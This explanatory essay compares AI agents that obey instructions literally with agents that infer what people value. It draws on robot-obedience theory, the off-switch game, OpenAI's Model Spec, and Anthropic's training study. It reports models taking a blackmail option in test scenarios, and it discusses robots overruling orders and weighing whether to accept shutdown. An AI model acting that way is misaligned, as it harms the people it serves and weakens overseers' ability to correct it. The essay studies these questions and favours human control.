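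Another option is to use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always pick out a chosen set of fixed ways of behaving. For the mixed basket, one reward could count red mushrooms and another green ones, and the speaker could ask for at least one point on each. Bowling and colleagues point out that expressing more in this way requires giving up at least one of the standard conditions for rational choice. The listener also could no longer compare two mushrooms by a single number, as every listener in the mushroom task does.

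## What follows for agents that act on what they are told?

An agent that hears "take the solid green one" can take the solid green mushroom, or it can work out what the speaker probably values and take whichever mushroom scores highest by those values. Usually both approaches will pick the same mushroom, but a designer has to decide what the agent should do when they differ. Sumers and colleagues hoped their work would encourage a shift from agents that obey language to agents that learn from it, though they thought following instructions might still be best where an agent needs no autonomy.

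*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had already compared the two designs mathematically. In its model, a person orders a particular action at every step, and the robot decides whether to comply. Because the robot gets a fresh order each time, obeying loses reward only when the person orders the wrong thing, whereas the literal learner in the mushroom experiment lost reward by applying one old order to new patches.

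### When people give bad orders

As in the mushroom task, an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The person chooses orders by a softmax, so they are more likely to give a good order than a bad one but sometimes make mistakes. An obedient robot carries out the latest order. An inferring robot treats all the orders so far as evidence about the weights, then takes the option with the highest estimated reward.

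Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as how much more reward it earns than it would by following the order. Obeying gives no advantage, so the robot must sometimes disobey to gain one. They prove that if the robot has the right model of the person and averages over all the reward functions that are still possible, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot at every step. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. As orders accumulate, the first robot's estimate of the reward function approaches the truth, and eventually it follows an order only when no other option is better.

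Suppose a mushroom guide names the best mushroom in four patches out of five, and in the fifth names one of the three at random. An obedient forager earns 1.40 per patch on average. A forager who has learned the whole table from the guide's earlier orders earns the maximum, 1.75. With a less reliable guide, the second forager's advantage would eventually be larger, but the table would take longer to learn because each order would be weaker evidence. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people who made more mistakes.

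In their everyday example, a self-driving car should give up control if its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches on manual mode by accident.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes every feature the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the model, the simulated robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could earn less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features had a much milder effect. The robot became more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it still earned more reward than the one that always obeyed.

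The mushroom task shows how much reward a forager can lose by ignoring a feature. Suppose one forager has learned the right values for the three colours but ignores texture, and another has learned the right values for the textures but ignores colour. Each picks at random among mushrooms that look equally good to it. The table gives the average reward per patch.

| Forager | Guide always right | Guide picks at random in one patch out of five |
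|---|---|---|
| **Obeys every order** | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| **Knows the whole table** | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| **Knows only the colours** | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **Knows only the textures** | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The forager who ignores texture does better than the obedient one only if the guide picks at random in more than one patch out of seven, and the forager who ignores colour does better than the obedient one only if the guide does so in more than four out of seven.

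Both foragers could improve by using the guide's order to break ties. The forager who knows only the colours would then earn 1.75 with a perfect guide and 1.70 with the less reliable one, because colour matters more than texture in this world and the guide makes up for what the forager doesn't know about texture. The forager who knows only the textures would still earn less than an obedient one, at 1.22 and 1.13 respectively, because it often forms a firm opinion from texture alone and so overrules a guide who is right.

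A robot that infers what people value can also disobey because its model is too simple. It has to disobey any order that no reward function in the model can justify. Suppose a coffee robot can add no sugar, one spoonful or two, and its model gives every spoonful the same value. If that value is positive, two spoonfuls are best, and if it is negative, none is best. The robot will never choose one spoonful, however often the customer orders it. Milli and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

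One suggested precaution is to give the robot more features than it seems to need. Another is to have it use the reward function that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring its prior beliefs. A robot that estimates rewards this way will follow a person's first order if any robot that infers rewards would. Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes doesn't change its choices, because the error only multiplies all its estimated values by the same number. The theoretically best robot lacks this protection because it has to weigh the orders against its prior beliefs, so it needs to know how reliable the orders are.

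The robot can also test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate from that order alone would have led it to the same choice. If the model is adequate, the choices should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model probably lacks some features and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this test improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

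The test would not catch the forager that ignores colour, though. If the guide says to take a striped green mushroom and leave a spotted blue one, this forager can conclude that stripes are good. If the guide next says to take a spotted green mushroom and leave a striped blue one, it can conclude that spots are good. Each order makes sense by itself, so the forager would notice the conflict only by comparing them. Even then, it couldn't be sure whether its model lacked a feature or the guide had made a mistake. A robot should obey in the first case and disobey in the second, so one that can't tell them apart doesn't know which to do.

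Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

### Arguments for obedience and for inference

Obedience is attractive partly because it makes an agent predictable, but it does so only when the instruction applies. When the named mushroom is missing, a literal listener picks at random, so a speaker may find it easier to predict an agent that looks for something similar.

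Obedience also works well when the agent needs little autonomy. If a reliable guide walks beside a forager and names the best mushroom in every patch, a forager who second-guesses the guide can only do worse. But people increasingly give agents long tasks and don't watch each step. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* said that OpenAI wants its models to look beyond specific instructions because they are taking more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions don't address. An agent in such a situation has to act on some view of what the person wants, even if its designers meant it only to obey.

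The more serious worry is that the agent will infer wrongly. Defenders of inference can reply that an agent that knows it may be wrong has a reason to let people correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. According to Milli and colleagues, the study found that this incentive depends on how uncertain the robot is and how rational the person is.

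Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that a planned action is worth +2 and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. It can go ahead or let a person decide who knows the true value but sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Letting the person decide has the higher expected value as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

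Uncertainty protects people only if the robot is uncertain when it ought to be. The forager who knows only the textures might be quite sure that a spotted blue mushroom is better than a striped green one, and would then overrule a fairly reliable guide who said otherwise. This is a good reason to combine inference with a rule that keeps people in control even when the agent is sure.

There is also a political argument for obedience. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains why the company wants its models to follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a huge number of people. This is a strong argument against replacing users' values with the company's,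 but a weaker one against the inference studied in this literature, where the listener tries to work out what the speaker values.

The main argument for inferring what people want is that they make mistakes and leave things out. But people may also want to make their own decisions, including bad ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally, because it fails in cases people didn't anticipate, and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because it substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The example is a user who wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model can point out the possible regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

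Milli and colleagues' robot can only obey or disobey. An agent that can talk can also tell the person that an order looks wrong, which often settles whether the person made a mistake or the agent's model is missing something. Someone who asks for a striped green mushroom when there is a spotted one beside it may have misread the patch, or may be buying it for a friend who likes stripes.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

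Language models learn much of how they should act from training documents, before a user asks them for anything. These documents aren't utterances by a speaker with a horizon, and training on them doesn't change a model the way a sentence changes a listener's beliefs about six feature values. Studies of such training therefore don't test the mushroom theory, but they raise a similar question about whether lessons from particular cases carry over to new situations as well as lessons about what matters.

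Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with Claude, a family of models made by the AI company Anthropic. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the unethical option 22% of the time on average across three tests, and the researchers wanted to stop it from doing so.

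They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests. The assistant behaved well in every example, but the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses to similar situations, with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values. They removed these instructions before training the model on the situations and responses, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, so the improvement must have come from something else in the responses, most likely the reasons the assistant gave.

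A third set of examples looked much less like the tests. In these, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. The table compares the results and gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | | 22% |
| **Similar to the tests, good behaviour only** | 30 million | 15% |
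| **Similar to the tests, with more ethical reasoning** | 30 million | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million | 1% |
| **Advice to users with dilemmas** | 3 million | 1% |

The advice examples achieved the same result as the largest set of test-like examples, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. This second result matters because good behaviour on the tests may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model whose training included cases like the tests, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included no such cases.

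Kutasov and colleagues also trained on advice examples made without the usual last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The rate was then 19%, not much better than with no training. The quality of the responses therefore mattered far more than the difference in setting between the examples and the tests. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

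Kutasov and colleagues also tried something closer to pure description. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution less well when they presented the same information as conversations in which the assistant answered questions about its values. They suggest that a model normally learns facts from documents, whereas a conversation may teach it that the assistant makes up answers to such questions.

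One explanation for these results is that an example, like an instruction, can have more than one possible reason behind it. If an example shows an AI declining to blackmail an engineer, the lesson could be that blackmail is wrong, or that an AI should behave well when an email mentions shutting it down. An explanation of why the AI declined can rule out the narrower lesson. Anthropic similarly argues that training on demonstrations can fail because they don't fully determine how the model should generalise, especially when the intended lesson is a complex principle. Its proposed method, model spec midtraining, adds a training stage to shape what a model learns from demonstrations.

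Kutasov and colleagues think teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour together works best. The flight-booking agent likewise did better when it had both a customer's words and choices than when it had either alone.

### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A model should serve what people value, and their instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the aim as understanding what people want rather than following their instructions word for word. On this view, an instruction is evidence of what the speaker wants, much as it is for a pragmatic listener.

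But the Spec also gives instructions an authority that they lack in the mushroom model. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of the chain of command. A pragmatic listener weighs all its evidence and could conclude that the person's latest instruction was a mistake. Under the Spec, the model should raise such a concern with the person. Mowshowitz notes that it should also check with people if it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

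This arrangement gets some of the benefit of inference at lower risk. The agent can use what it has inferred to fill gaps in an instruction, just as a forager who can't find the named mushroom looks for the nearest match. If the inference is wrong, the damage is limited to those gaps. But the agent will carry out some mistaken orders when the person ignores its warning or isn't there to hear it.

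The Spec also covers how far to generalise from what someone says, the problem that led Sumers and colleagues to their latent-horizon listener. According to KIberblick, a model shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is. It should also keep track of which preferences the user stated and which it inferred. An agent asked to book an aisle seat shouldn't assume the user always wants one, but a user who says "I prefer aisle seats" means it to apply to later flights too.

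*PairPref* finds that models apply stored preferences where they aren't relevant. This suggests that such a rule is needed, though it doesn't show whether models also generalise too much from one-off requests.

An agent that ignored one-off requests would waste useful evidence, since the latent-horizon listener gained a good deal by drawing conclusions from the mushroom guides' instructions. KIberblick's summary rules out saving a request as a fixed preference, but it seems an agent could still treat it as weak evidence that later requests could strengthen.

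There is still a good argument for caution about storing preferences. If an agent misses a lasting preference, the user has to repeat a sentence, but if it wrongly stores one, it may act on the mistake for months without the user knowing why. The mushroom model counts only the reward from each choice, so it leaves out the effort of finding and correcting a false belief.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want this merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI wants an explicit request even if the model's guess would be correct, since a model that acted on such guesses would tend to flatter people.

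When a decision is unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should state its assumption or ask. KIberblick gives the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. The original instruction to pay the bills doesn't settle what to do, because the user probably wasn't thinking of fraud. This resembles the case of a robot that encounters lava after its designer planned only for dirt and grass.

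The agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose that answering a question takes time worth £2 to the user, and that paying a fraudster loses the whole amount. For a bill of £1,000, the agent should ask if the chance of fraud is above 0.2%. For a bill of £5, it should ask only if the chance is above 40%. An agent that always asked would be safe but annoying, and users might start approving its requests without reading them.

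Like a training document, the Spec is not an utterance by a speaker with a horizon. It shows how OpenAI has chosen to combine obedience with inference, but not whether that combination works. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have answers that several considerations all support, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Some patches in the mushroom task have the same problem. If the only mushrooms in view are a spotted green one and a striped blue one, almost any sensible view of the guide's values explains an order to take the green one. A patch with a striped green mushroom and a spotted blue one would reveal more, because the guide would have to choose between a good colour and a good texture.
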